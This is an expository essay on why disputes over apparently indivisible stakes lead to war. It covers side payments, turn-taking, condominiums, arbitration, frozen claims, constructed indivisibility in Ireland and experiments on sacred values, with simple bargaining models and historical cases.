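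Davis's *War as a Redistributive Problem* models a similar conflict between groups that benefit from war and groups that benefit from peace. If a government can move money between them at no cost, it should choose whichever option is worth more to the country and compensate the losers, even if it cares 1,000 times more about the group that benefits from war. If some of the money is lost in the transfer, the government may choose war because it cannot cheaply compensate that group for peace. But these transfer losses can also make war less likely if they make it harder to share the gains from war with everyone else.

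The Louisiana and Alaska purchases avoided many of these obstacles. The United States paid France $15 million in 1803, much of it borrowed, and Russia $7.2 million in 1867. Both territories were far from the seller's homeland and hard to defend, so the sellers gave up less than they would have by selling land at home. Neither Napoleon nor the Russian tsar had to face voters afterwards. Payments were also familiar in eighteenth-century diplomacy. Fearon quotes the historian Paul Schroeder, who called patronage, bribes and corruption "a major element" of international relations at the time.

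Cuba, which McKinley considered buying in 1898, was a harder case. The United States could afford the island, but Spain had spent three years fighting a rebellion to keep it, and many Spaniards considered it part of their country. A payment to the Spanish treasury would not have protected the government from blame for giving up the island. A sale would not have satisfied the Cuban rebels either, because they were fighting for independence.

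## Taking turns and sharing control

A side payment leaves one party with the whole object. The parties can instead keep the object whole and share it, by dividing the time each holds it, the tasks each performs or the authority over it. These arrangements do not require a buyer with enough money or a seller willing to put a price on its claim.

### When a side will hand over its turn

Suppose A and B take turns, a year at a time, holding an object worth $100 a year to its holder. Both value next year's money at 90 percent of this year's (δ = 0.9). When A's year ends, it can hand over the object or fight to keep it for good. If it hands over the object, it gets nothing this year, $100 next year, nothing the year after and so on, which is worth $474 today. Owning the object forever would be worth $1,000. If A has an even chance of winning and a fight would destroy a fifth of the value, A expects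 $400 from fighting, so it hands over the object, and B does the same a year later.

More generally, let q be a side's chance of winning a fight while it is in possession. Measured in years of benefit, handing over is worth δ + δ³ + δ⁵ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ²). Fighting is worth q(1 − d)/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that the side due to hand over will do so if

δ/(1 + δ) ≥ q(1 − d).

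The left side rises with patience but never exceeds one half, because a party that takes equal turns holds the object only half the time. The table gives the results when a fight would destroy a fifth of the value (d = 0.2).

| Chance of winning while in possession | Lowest δ from one turn to the next | Longest turn if δ is 0.9 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.47 | About 7 years |
| 50% | 0.67 | Nearly 4 years |
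| 60% | 0.92 | About 9 months |
| 65% | None is high enough | None |

Short turns are easier to sustain because the side that hands over the object has less time to wait before getting it back. If two rivals were equally likely to win a fight, they could swap the object every three years, but with five-year turns the first holder would rather fight than hand it over.

They also have to decide who goes first. In the example with one-year turns, going first is worth $526 and going second is worth $474. A coin toss can settle this, and the loser will accept the result because going second is worth more than the $400 value of fighting.

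### Possession that makes the holder stronger

Turn-taking fails if holding the object gives a side too much of an advantage in a fight. With d = 0.2, even perfectly patient sides will not hand it over if their chance of winning while holding it is above 62.5 percent. If the two sides are otherwise equal, handing it over at that limit cuts a side's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, to 37.5 percent, which is the same drop at which a patient state launches a preventive war in Powell's model. Passing a fortress back and forth therefore creates the kind of power shift that Powell considers the usual source of commitment problems.

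Fearon gives the example of the 1939 Winter War. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. Fearon points out that such a dispute can appear to be about an indivisible stake when the real obstacle is commitment. The Finns would have had the same reason to distrust an offer to take turns with the islands.

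Patience can make war more likely. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) studies territory that adds to its holder's strength and can change hands only in fixed pieces. If a state cares enough about the future, it will fight a dissatisfied rival rather than give up even the smallest piece, because the loss would weaken it in every later negotiation. In the turn-taking model, by contrast, patience helps because the side that gives up the object expects to get it back.

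Unequal turns can compensate for a lasting difference in strength. Fearon imagines one candidate for the Spanish throne ruling for three years and the other for one. Suppose A would win a fight 65 percent of the time, whoever held the object. If both sides are very patient, A will accept a schedule that gives it the object at least 52 percent of the time, and B will accept one that gives it at least 28 percent, so they can agree. But if whichever side held the object would win 65 percent of the time, each would need to hold it at least 52 percent of the time, and no schedule could satisfy both.

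Fearon's 1996 paper treats alternation between different divisions of land as a theoretical curiosity, since states that dislike risk would prefer a steady split. This objection is weaker for the party in the earlier example that values half the land at only a quarter of the value of the whole. Having all the land half the time would be worth about twice as much to that party as always having half.

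France and Spain take turns with Pheasant Island, a 200-metre island in the river between Hendaye and Irun. According to Pereira (2024), Spain looks after it from 1 February to 31 July and France for the other six months. The two countries made the island joint property in 1856 and began taking turns in 1901. The arrangement was still in place in March 2026, according to that month's version of Wikipedia's *Condominium (international law)*.

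Nobody lives on the island, and holding it gives neither country a military advantage, so each gives up almost nothing at a handover. Its history shows that two states can keep to a schedule for more than a century. Taking turns on a throne would be much harder, because a reigning monarch usually commands the army and controls the treasury, which would push q well above one half.

### Joint sovereignty

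Two states can avoid handovers by governing a territory together, which international lawyers call a condominium. *Condominium Arrangements in International Practice* (Samuels, 2008) defines a condominium as joint sovereignty by two or more states over a territory. The states still have to agree on how to run it. If a war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value and the sides are equally strong, both will prefer equal joint control to war as long as their quarrels and duplicated work waste less than a fifth of that value.

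Britain and France shared control of the New Hebrides, a chain of Pacific islands, from 1906 to 1980. Each had authority over its own citizens on the islands, and they governed the indigenous population jointly. A British and a French resident commissioner had to agree on major decisions. The Joint Court had one British judge, one French judge and a neutral third. The islands had two police forces, two official languages and two official currencies. The two governments contributed equally to a fund for shared services such as public works and public health.

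Samuels considers the condominium notable for how long it lasted and how well it incorporated local traditions. It also kept two colonial powers from fighting over the islands, but it served the islanders less well. *New Hebrides Condominium*, an account of the islands' government, explains that the islanders owed allegiance to neither power and that the three administrations (British, French and joint) began to merge only in 1978. The islands became independent as Vanuatu two years later.

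Britain and France were on good terms for most of this period, so the case offers little evidence about rivals on the verge of war. The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht, whom Samuels quotes, suggested that a condominium may work only between states that already cooperate, and that such states will usually find a simpler solution.

Samuels's best example in reply is Moresnet, a small district with a valuable zinc mine on the border between Prussia and the Netherlands. The two states could not agree who owned it, so in 1816 they agreed to govern it together. Belgium took over the Dutch role after becoming independent in 1830. Under this arrangement, the existing French legal code stayed in force unless both governments agreed to change it, and people in a civil lawsuit could choose a Belgian or a Prussian court. The original residents did not have to serve in either army.

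Moresnet lasted almost a century, which is strong evidence that neighbours can share a territory they both want. But neither state dropped its claim, and around 1900 Prussia became more aggressive and was accused of obstructing the administration. Germany annexed the district in 1915, and the Treaty of Versailles gave it to Belgium in 1919.

Prussia and Austria tried a looser version in 1865 after taking the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark. They kept joint sovereignty over both, but Prussia administered Schleswig and Austria administered Holstein. Samuels credits their shared conservative ideology with helping the arrangement work, but this seems to overstate its success, since they were at war with each other within a year. Prussia won and took both duchies. Dividing the administration had spared them daily negotiations but left neither with much control over what the other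 did.

Samuels finds that condominiums between neighbours have generally not lasted as long as those over distant colonies. Colonial powers could leave more decisions to local people and had fewer problems with borders and citizenship. They probably also had less at stake.

### Rooms, hours and functions

Six Christian communities share the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, which many Christians believe contains the sites of Jesus's crucifixion and tomb. Their arrangement, called the Status Quo, rests on Ottoman decrees of 1757 and 1852. It fixes which community holds each chapel, who may clean which steps and lamps, and when each may hold services and processions. The communities may not change a shared area unless the others concerned agree.

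These rules have kept the church open to all six communities through three changes of government in Jerusalem since the First World War began. They have also made small things worth fighting over, because cleaning or repairing something can count as evidence of owning it. Each side therefore has reason to resist even a trivial concession if its rivals could use it as a precedent. In 2002, a Coptic monk moved a chair into the shade on the roof, Ethiopian monks took this as a claim to the space, and the fight that followed put eleven people in hospital. Repairs have been slow for the same reason. The British authorities braced the shrine over the tomb with iron girders in 1947, and the communities did not begin a full restoration until 2016.

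In Hebron, Jews and Muslims both revere the building over the Cave of the Patriarchs, where tradition places the tombs of Abraham and his family. After an Israeli settler killed 29 Muslim worshippers there in 1994, Israel divided the building into separate halls with separate entrances for Muslims and Jews. It also gave each community the whole building to itself for ten days a year, mainly on that community's holidays. This schedule gives each side access to every tomb on the days that matter most to it, which physical division alone could not do.

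Both communities still pray at the shrine in Hebron, but the Israeli army controls the entrances and can close the building, and many Palestinians see the arrangement as imposed on them. The case therefore shows that a strong enforcer can make a shared shrine work, but it is weak evidence that the two sides would have chosen this division themselves.

Governments can also divide functions. Spain has long claimed Gibraltar, which Britain captured in 1704, and Samuels lists it among the places for which people have proposed a condominium. Gibraltar's voters rejected shared sovereignty by almost 99 percent in a 2002 referendum. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that under a treaty between Britain and the European Union, Spanish police will work alongside Gibraltar's border agents at its port and airport, carrying out entry and exit checks for the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free travel zone.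 Gibraltar's authorities keep control of immigration, policing and justice.

The checks at the land border ended in July 2026, and the German broadcaster DW described crowds crossing freely in both directions after midnight. The treaty does not settle who owns Gibraltar. The territory stays British, while Spain in English (2026) quotes a statement that the deal was made "without renouncing Spanish claims to the isthmus and the return of Gibraltar". When the border opened, the treaty was only provisionally in force because the parliaments still had to ratify it, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara. It is too new to show whether the division will survive a serious quarrel, but it shows that governments can divide the work at a border while both still claim the land.

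### Custody by a third party

If holding the disputed object would make either side too strong, the two sides can let a third party hold it. At the Church of the Holy Sepulchre, two Muslim families have shared responsibility for the main door for centuries, with one keeping the key and the other opening the door. None of the Christian communities can lock the others out, and the families have no claim to the church.

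A more valuable stake needs a stronger third party to hold it. After the Second World War, Italy and Yugoslavia wanted the port city of Trieste and the land around it. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy made the area a free territory, and the United Nations Security Council guaranteed its independence. Until a governor could take over, British and American forces would run the northern zone and Yugoslav forces the southern one.

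Samuels reports that Yugoslavia absorbed its zone as soon as the treaty took effect. No governor ever took office, and in 1954 Italy and Yugoslavia divided the territory roughly along the line between the zones. The treaty had given Yugoslavia control of part of the disputed territory, and the Security Council had no force in place to remove it. A similar United Nations plan for Jerusalem never took effect because Israel and Jordan opposed it.

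### Binding arbitration

An arbitrator can award the whole prize to one side or design a way to share it, though sharing is less common. The Carter Center's *Solving Territorial Conflicts*, a review of methods for settling border disputes, notes that arbitrators usually have to stay strictly within the mandate the parties give them, while mediators have more freedom.

Even awarding the whole prize to one side can work when the prize is small. Botswana and Namibia asked the International Court of Justice to rule on an uninhabited island in the Chobe River. In 1999 the court gave it to Botswana, and Namibia accepted the decision. Ethiopia and Eritrea, which had just fought a war over their border, also agreed to binding arbitration by a commission. The commission announced its decision in 2002, but nobody was ready to enforce it. Ethiopia rejected the decision and did not promise to accept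 it until 2018.

The arbitration over Brčko, a town in northern Bosnia, awarded shared control of the town and provided for an enforcer. It lies on the route between the Serb-held west of the country and Serbia. At the 1995 Dayton peace talks, which ended the Bosnian war, none of the delegations would concede Brčko, and Samuels writes that this issue alone threatened to wreck the talks. The delegations agreed to let an arbitration panel decide.

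In 1999 the panel made Brčko a self-governing district that belongs to both of Bosnia's entities, the Serb Republic and the Bosniak-Croat Federation. Neither may govern it. The panel kept the power to change its award, and warned that it could give the district to one entity if the other seriously obstructed the plan. Each entity therefore risked losing its share if it tried to take the whole district. International troops were in the country, and an American supervisor with the power to impose laws oversaw the district until 2012.

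Fighting over Brčko has not resumed, probably in large part because of the outside troops and the supervisor. The case therefore supports Powell's argument that parties can settle such a dispute if something binds them to the agreement. It also shows that binding them can take a lot of outside effort, even for one town.

### Leaving the question open

Some disputes do not need an answer yet. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlap. In 1952, Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party that was landing at Hope Bay. Seven years later, these countries and five others signed the Antarctic Treaty, which freezes the claims:

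- No country gives up its claim by signing, and none has to recognise anyone else's.
- Nothing that a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim.
- No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

The second rule removes the main reason to race for possession, because building another station does not strengthen a country's legal claim. The treaty also bans military bases and lets the main parties inspect each other's stations, which makes it harder for anyone to gain an advantage in secret. It came into force in 1961 and has no expiry date.

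Postponement works best when the parties can use the object together in the meantime. Suppose sole control of a territory is worth 1 a year to either side, and sharing it without settling ownership is worth g a year to each. If the sides are equally strong, a patient side that expects a fight to yield 0.4 a year will keep waiting as long as g is at least 0.4. In Antarctica, g is high because one country's research does little to prevent another's. It would fall if most of the continent's value came from minerals that only one country could extract. A 1991 agreement bans mining, but the parties can reopen the question more easily from 2048.

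In 1939, the United States and Britain both claimed the Pacific islands of Canton and Enderbury, and they postponed the question of ownership by sharing control. The Americans wanted a place to land aircraft, while the British mainly wanted phosphate. They agreed to run the islands together for fifty years without prejudice to either claim, and an American company could build an airport that British aircraft would also use for a fee. The two countries never had to resolve their competing claims, because the islands became part of independent Kiribati in 1979.

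Delay is less useful when one side expects to grow stronger, because a treaty that freezes the claims does not stop the balance of power from shifting. The declining side may prefer to fight now, for the same reason that it would reject instalments from a rising rival.

### The claim that sovereignty cannot be divided

If sovereignty is indivisible, as Bodin and Hobbes believed, joint sovereignty is a contradiction. *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty* quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote that "sovereignty over the same territory cannot reside simultaneously in two different authorities". Bodin argued that if a king, the nobles and the people tried to share supreme power, they would fight until one had all of it. He blamed the weakness of Denmark and Sweden on such a struggle.

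This argument combines a definition with a prediction. The definition rules out two holders of supreme authority, but not a division of the powers that go with it. Samuels accepts that a territory needs a final authority but replies that this can be a procedure both states have agreed on, such as a ruling by an independent court. Lauterpacht doubted that condominiums were practical but saw nothing in legal theory to prevent a permanent division of sovereignty. Even the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who thought supreme authority must rest in one person or assembly, acknowledged that several people often hold it jointly or in parts.

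Bodin's prediction is more relevant to bargaining, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. Schleswig and Holstein fit it well, but Andorra, a small state between France and Spain, does not. Andorra has had two princes since 1278. One is the Bishop of Urgell in Catalonia, and the other was originally a French count, whose rights passed to the king of France and then to the French president. Its 1993 constitution transferred most power to elected institutions but kept both princes as joint heads of state. So even a throne can have two holders at once if the rules allow it. Other settlements leave sovereignty with one state and divide the powers of government, as in Northern Ireland, where rival parties govern together.

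*On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty* adds that the old theory may have made such divisions easier, because it defined supreme authority as a single thing and so people knew what there was to divide. But the theory can also prevent a compromise. Samuels cites the British politician Edmund Burke, who warned before the American Revolution that insisting on indivisible British sovereignty might provoke the colonies to rebel. A looser union that let the colonies run their own local affairs might have avoided the war. Samuels doubts that leaders of the time could have accepted one, because they thought of sovereignty as something a state either had or lacked.

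## How divisible stakes come to be treated as indivisible

In the 1880s, the British prime minister William Gladstone proposed a looser union with Ireland, and most of Ireland's members of parliament supported it. Between 1912 and 1921 this compromise became impossible, and the dispute continued to cause violence until the 1990s. Ireland's geography had not changed, so it cannot explain why a divisible stake became indivisible.

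### Justifications that rule out a compromise

The political scientist Stacie Goddard argues that divisible stakes came to be treated as indivisible because of how politicians justified their claims to them. This is usually called constructed indivisibility, because it comes from the parties' arguments and not from the physical nature of the good.

Goddard (2009), in *Constructing Indivisibility*, rejects two other explanations of indivisibility. Rational-choice theorists reduce it to another bargaining problem, which for Powell is commitment. Goddard replies that a territory can be indivisible as a social fact even if an outsider could easily draw a line across it. Other scholars attribute indivisibility to religious and ethnic attachments. But politicians can use the same identity to support quite different demands, so identity alone cannot determine whether they will share land.

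Goddard describes the process in a summary quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009). Politicians compete for support, so they look for arguments that will rally people at home or put pressure on an opponent. Most of them pursue their own interests and do not want a war. But an argument that wins over one group can alienate another, and leaders can become trapped in positions from which they cannot recognise the other side's demands as legitimate. Goddard notes in *Uncommon Ground* that some justifications have the opposite effect, building ties between coalitions and helping each side accept that the other has a valid claim.

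Suppose two governments both demand a valley. If one says it needs the water, the other can offer water. But if the first says the valley has always belonged to its nation, an offer of half the valley denies that claim.

The bargaining model can represent this as a loss of political support from compromising. Suppose two evenly matched governments dispute a territory worth 1, and a war would do each of them damage worth 0.1. Each expects 0.4 from a war, so both would accept an even split. Now suppose each has told its supporters that the whole territory is theirs by right, and would lose support worth 0.15 if it gave up any of it. An even split is then worth only 0.35 to each, so they fight.

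If these political costs are kA and kB, A needs a share of at least p − cA + kA, and B will let A have at most p + cB − kB. The range of compromises therefore has width

cA + cB − kA − kB,

and it disappears when the political costs of compromise add up to more than the costs of war. This assumes that supporters forgive a leader who fights and loses. If they punished defeat as severely as compromise, each government in the example would expect only 0.325 from a war, and both would still accept the even split.

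### How Ireland became indivisible

The Act of Union of 1801 placed Ireland under the parliament in London. In the 1830s the Catholic leader Daniel O'Connell campaigned to repeal it and give Ireland its own legislature. He did not want Ireland to leave the empire. Goddard's *Introduction* (2009) to the Irish case quotes him describing the Irish crown as "inseparably annexed to the crown of Great Britain". The campaign had failed by the mid-1840s.

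The later movement for Home Rule asked for less. Its supporters wanted an elected Irish parliament to handle certain domestic matters while Britain remained sovereign. As the historian Matthew Kelly explains, they wanted neither secession nor repeal of the Act of Union. Home Rulers won most of Ireland's seats at every general election from 1874 to 1910. The House of Commons rejected a Home Rule bill in 1886, and the House of Lords rejected another in 1893.

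The Liberals and their Irish allies introduced a third bill on 11 April 1912 and, according to Goddard's *Ulster Will Fight* (2009), expected it to pass by a large majority. But the Conservatives now refused to allow any Irish parliament unless the north, where most Protestants lived, stayed outside it. Irish nationalists regarded Ireland as one nation and saw partition as an attack on it. They also began to present their demand for self-government as a demand for a republic and rejected the allegiance to the Crown that O'Connell had taken for granted.

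Each side now saw one of the two obvious compromises as illegitimate. A parliament for the whole island would put Ulster's Protestants under a government they rejected, and partition would break up what nationalists saw as one nation. Unionists and nationalists both raised volunteer forces. Parliament passed Home Rule in 1914 but suspended it when the First World War began, and in the 1918 election the separatist party Sinn Féin replaced the Home Rulers. A war with Britain from 1919 to 1921 ended in a treaty that gave most of Ireland self-government within the empire and left six northern counties in the United Kingdom. The nationalists then fought a civil war over the treaty, largely because it required an oath of fidelity to the king.

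Goddard argues that neither identity nor interests can explain the change. Religion and nationality had divided Irish people throughout the nineteenth century, yet in Goddard's account all sides considered shared sovereignty legitimate during that time. And their interests were not polarised in 1912.

The earlier period may have been less flexible than this suggests. Kelly writes that opposition to Home Rule did much to define the Conservative Party in the late Victorian period. The slogan "Ulster will fight" dates from 1886, when the Conservative politician Randolph Churchill used it against Gladstone's first Home Rule bill.

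The balance of power had also changed. Until 1911 the House of Lords could block Home Rule permanently, so unionists risked little by discussing it. A new law then reduced the Lords' veto to a delay of about two years. Unionists now faced the prospect of an Irish parliament that could use its powers to demand more, which is a commitment problem of the kind Powell describes. This explanation and Goddard's are compatible, since the new threat gave politicians a reason to choose harsher arguments. But the Ulster case alone cannot show how much the arguments and the threat each contributed to the change.

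Elden (2010), in *Thinking territory politically*, praises Goddard's case studies but objects that they include too little about who draws the boundaries. In 1918 nationalists were a majority in Ireland as a whole but unionists were in the north-east, so both could appeal to majority rule and reach opposite conclusions. Promising to let the people of Northern Ireland decide their own future means accepting the border that nationalists considered part of the problem.

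### The 1998 agreement

Partition moved the dispute to Northern Ireland, where the Troubles, nearly three decades of violence, began in the late 1960s. Goddard (2009), in *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)*, puts the toll at 3,624 dead and 40,000 injured.

Negotiators in Northern Ireland found a workable division long before the violence ended. The Sunningdale Agreement of 1973 set up a government shared by unionists and nationalists, and a council linking it to the Republic of Ireland. A strike by unionist workers brought that government down within five months. The agreement that succeeded in 1998 was similar enough that the nationalist politician Seamus Mallon called it "Sunningdale for slow learners". A lack of possible settlements therefore cannot explain the 25 years between the two agreements.

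In *Brokering Peace*, a later article, Goddard argues that the 1998 talks succeeded because of brokers, people who can present a settlement as consistent with the principles of several coalitions. On this account, the brokers could build a coalition for the agreement and isolate its opponents, even though the parties' interests had not changed and the people who wanted to wreck a deal remained.

Both sides could present the terms of the agreement as consistent with their aims. Unionists could say that the union was safe, because Northern Ireland would stay in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority there wanted it to. Ireland replaced its constitutional claim to the north with an aspiration to unity by consent, which let nationalists say that their goal remained. Residents could be British, Irish or both. Voters on each side of the border approved the agreement on the same day, by 71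 percent in Northern Ireland and 94 percent in the Republic. The two votes also dealt with the problem of who should decide, because nationalists could point to a majority across the island and unionists to a majority in the north.

In the model, brokers like these reduce kA and kB, the political costs of accepting the division of the territory, without changing the division itself. Mediators can therefore look for ways to reduce these costs as well as for a better dividing line.

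Historians disagree about whether brokers were decisive. *The Good Friday Agreement* (2019) says that peace "has a thousand fathers" and that studies have credited many factors. One is that by the late 1980s neither the Irish Republican Army nor the British army expected to win outright. The settlement is also incomplete. The shared government has collapsed several times, and walls still separate some Protestant and Catholic neighbourhoods in Belfast.

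### Vows as a bargaining tactic

The politicians Goddard describes make a stake indivisible by accident, but a party can also do so on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling pointed out that a negotiator who cannot retreat can force the other side to retreat. A government can therefore gain by publicly vowing never to divide a territory, if its voters would punish it for breaking the vow.

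In the example with war costs of 0.1 each, both governments would accept any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose A makes a vow that would cost it 0.15 to break. A now needs at least 0.55, so the acceptable range shrinks to 0.55–0.6, and any compromise gives A more than half. To get this larger share, A has made every compromise worse for itself. If breaking the vow cost A more than 0.2, no compromise would be acceptable to both governments.

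If B makes a vow at the same moment that carries the same penalty, B will let A have no more than 0.45, while A still needs 0.55. Either vow alone would have left a deal possible, but the two together cause a war.

A vow not to divide the stake works as a tactic only if breaking it would hurt the government that made it. So even a government that would privately have been content with half may no longer be able to accept it. An outsider who dismisses the vow as a bluff could therefore misjudge what the government will do, even if the vow was made only as a tactic. The constraint can weaken with time, since voters forget and a new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promises.

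### Fear of setting a precedent

A government that rules several ethnic regions may also refuse to divide a territory because it fears that if it lets one region go, the others will demand the same. The political scientist Monica Toft developed this argument in *The Geography of Ethnic Conflict* (2003). The region's people may refuse to compromise too, because they see control of their homeland as part of their identity. Toft expects war when both sides treat the territory as indivisible, and she uses the argument to explain why Russia fought over Chechnya.

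Suppose a government has five similar regions, and one demands autonomy. Granting it would cost the government $5 billion, and suppressing the demand would cost $8 billion. If this were the only region, the government would give way. But if granting autonomy gave each of the other four an even chance of winning the same concession, the government would expect to lose another $10 billion. The expected cost of conceding would then be $15 billion, so the government would fight.

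Compensation cannot solve the problem here. If autonomy is worth $5 billion to the region, the region would pay at most $5 billion for it, and the government would still lose $10 billion. In the standard model, one side gains whatever the other gives up. This is not true when a concession sets a precedent, because most of the government's loss comes from its dealings with regions that are not part of the negotiation.

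Fear of precedent depends partly on private information. If the other regions knew exactly what the government was willing to fight over, they would learn nothing from one concession. Governments worry because a concession may look like weakness. They can reduce this danger by justifying the concession on grounds that no other region could use, such as a treaty or a separate legal history. The same fear can arise in very small disputes, as it does among the communities in the Church of the Holy Sepulchre.

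### Disputes that harden with age

In *The Path to Intractability*, Hassner (2006) argues that territorial disputes become harder to settle as they age, even when the land has little economic or military value. Over time, the parties see the territory as more unified, define its boundaries more clearly and find it harder to think of a substitute. These changes correspond to Hassner's three conditions for indivisibility, so a dispute that did not meet them at the start may meet them a generation later.

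Hassner thinks observers can forecast early on how far a territorial dispute will harden, based on how the parties first perceive the territory's unity, boundaries and value, and on whether physical obstacles prevent them from expanding and settling there. He does not think anyone can predict when a particular dispute will end, because the causes of a settlement come from outside this process.

If Hassner is right, delay is more dangerous than the previous section's examples suggest. In the simple model, two patient sides lose nothing by leaving a question open while both use the territory. But if compromise becomes politically harder for them each year, a deal they could reach today may be impossible in ten years. Antarctica may have avoided this because its climate discourages settlement and the treaty prevents new activities from strengthening a claim.

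Old disputes would look harder to settle even if no dispute changed, because the easier ones tend to settle sooner. Suppose half of all new disputes are easy, with a 20 percent chance of being settled each year, and half are hard, with a 2 percent chance. After ten years, about 88 percent of the unsettled disputes are hard ones, and the average chance of settlement has dropped from 11 percent a year to about 4 percent. To show that disputes harden, researchers have to follow the same dispute over time and find that the parties' perceptions changed.

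Ireland only partly fits Hassner's argument. English and Irish people had been in conflict for centuries before they came close to agreeing on Home Rule, so the dispute's age alone had not made the stake indivisible. The separate question of Ulster became urgent only in 1912 and then hardened quickly. That dispute took more than 80 years to settle, which is consistent with Hassner's view that a hardened dispute can still end.

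### Offering money for a sacred value

In these political accounts, leaders refuse to compromise because of what their supporters would do. A survey experiment can test whether supporters react this way. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports such an experiment with three groups in the West Bank and Gaza: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

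All the participants opposed the compromises. The researchers also asked whether they would accept such a compromise if the benefit to their people were large enough. Those who said that no benefit could justify it held the issue as a sacred value, and the researchers called them moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46 percent were absolutists about giving up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 percent were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel. More than 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

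Each survey contained two experiments. The researchers randomly assigned a third of the participants to consider a peace deal on its own, a third the same deal with a material incentive, and a third the same deal with a symbolic concession by the other side. Every deal included a Jewish state and a Palestinian state.

| Group | What their side would do | Material incentive | Symbolic concession |
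|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
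| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as legitimate but admit no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
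| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return as legitimate |

The incentive made settlers and students who were not absolutists less angry about the deal and less supportive of violence against it, as an economist would expect. It made absolutists, including absolutist refugees, angrier and more supportive of violence. Absolutist settlers also reacted badly when the incentive was peace and prosperity rather than money.

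Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. Ginges and colleagues report the effect on extreme reactions as a change in the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

- Among students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell to 0.518 of what they were for the plain deal.
- Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell to 0.25 of their previous level.
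- Among refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell to 0.519 of their previous level.

If one person in five had an extreme reaction to the plain deal, multiplying the odds of that reaction by 0.518 would reduce the share to about one in nine, and multiplying them by 0.25 would reduce it to about one in 17.

Participants did not think the symbolic concessions made a deal more likely to succeed. This matters because an apology could have worked by convincing people that the other side would keep its promises. That reassurance would partly solve a commitment problem and would have nothing to do with sacred values.

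### What the experiments imply for side payments

In the earlier model, a payment of t made the recipient no better or worse off when the stake was nonfungible. The experiments suggest that the payment can make it worse off. Suppose a party expects 0.4 from a war and values a proposed deal at 0.35. Adding a payment worth 0.1 would persuade an ordinary party to accept. But if an absolutist feels insulted by the payment and now values the deal at 0.3, the gap between war and the deal has doubled from 0.05 to 0.1, and a larger payment might widen it further.

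An apology might close the gap without any material concession, but it can still be hard to make, because the symbolic concessions in the table require the other side to give up something sacred of its own. In interviews from 2006 that Ginges and colleagues cite, a Hamas spokesman wanted Israel to apologise for 1948 before any talks about the right of return, while a retired Israeli general wanted Hamas to recognise the Jewish state before Israel would deal with it. If each side waits for the other, neither will concede, so they may have to make their statements at the same time, as in other exchanges between parties who distrust each other.

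How a population responds to an offer of money depends on how many absolutists it contains. More than half of the settlers were not absolutists, so a payment could reduce opposition among most of them while making the rest more willing to use violence. A government that needs only majority support might accept that risk, but one that needs nearly everyone to acquiesce might not.

The participants were judging imaginary deals, and they reported feelings and predictions, not actions, so less anger about a deal doesn't show that they would accept it. They were also ordinary people, not the leaders who negotiate treaties. Nobody can randomly assign a person to hold a sacred value, so the absolutists may have differed from the others in ways that would also explain their reactions.

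The statistics also call for some caution because Ginges and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which test for a difference only in the predicted direction and make it easier to reach significance. Most of their results would remain significant in a two-tailed test. The weakest result is the drop in settlers' average support for violence after a symbolic concession, where the p-value was about 0.06 and would be about 0.12 with a two-tailed test. The result for settlers' intense support for violence is clearer, although the reported test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.009, not the 0.003 in the paper.

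### Later evidence on sacred values

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) used real money to test which answers people would refuse to sell. Forty-three adults chose between paired statements, from "You are a dog person" and its opposite to statements about God and killing. They could then offer to sell any answer for between $1 and $100, but had to sign a document stating the opposite of each answer they sold.

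On average, participants put 59 percent of their answers up for sale. Most either asked for $1 or refused to sell. When 28 of them chose again 6 to 14 months later, they repeated 96 percent of the answers they had refused to sell. They explained most of those answers in terms of right and wrong, but seldom did so for the answers they had sold. In brain scans of 32 participants, the unsold values were associated with activity in areas that other studies had linked to recalling rules. This fits the idea that people treat a sacred value as a rule rather than weighing it against a price, though activity in one brain area can have several meanings.

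The experiment could not show that these values had no price, because nobody could ask for more than $100. Its results also suggest caution with surveys. For every pair of statements, more people were willing to sell their answer than had said they would take money to change their behaviour. Signing a piece of paper is a much smaller concession than changing how one lives, but some people may still have found it easier to refuse when no money was offered.

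Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, reviews the later work and reports that material offers backfired in further surveys. Atran also describes studies in Iran, where sanctions increased support for the nuclear programme among some people, mostly religious supporters of the government in rural areas, who saw it as a sacred mission. In a brain-imaging study, people who felt socially excluded began treating values as sacred that had only been important to them before. Outside pressure might therefore create new sacred values as well as strengthen old ones. Much of this evidence comes from Atran's own research group, and Atran and Ginges also co-authored the experiment with real money, so these studies are not independent replications.

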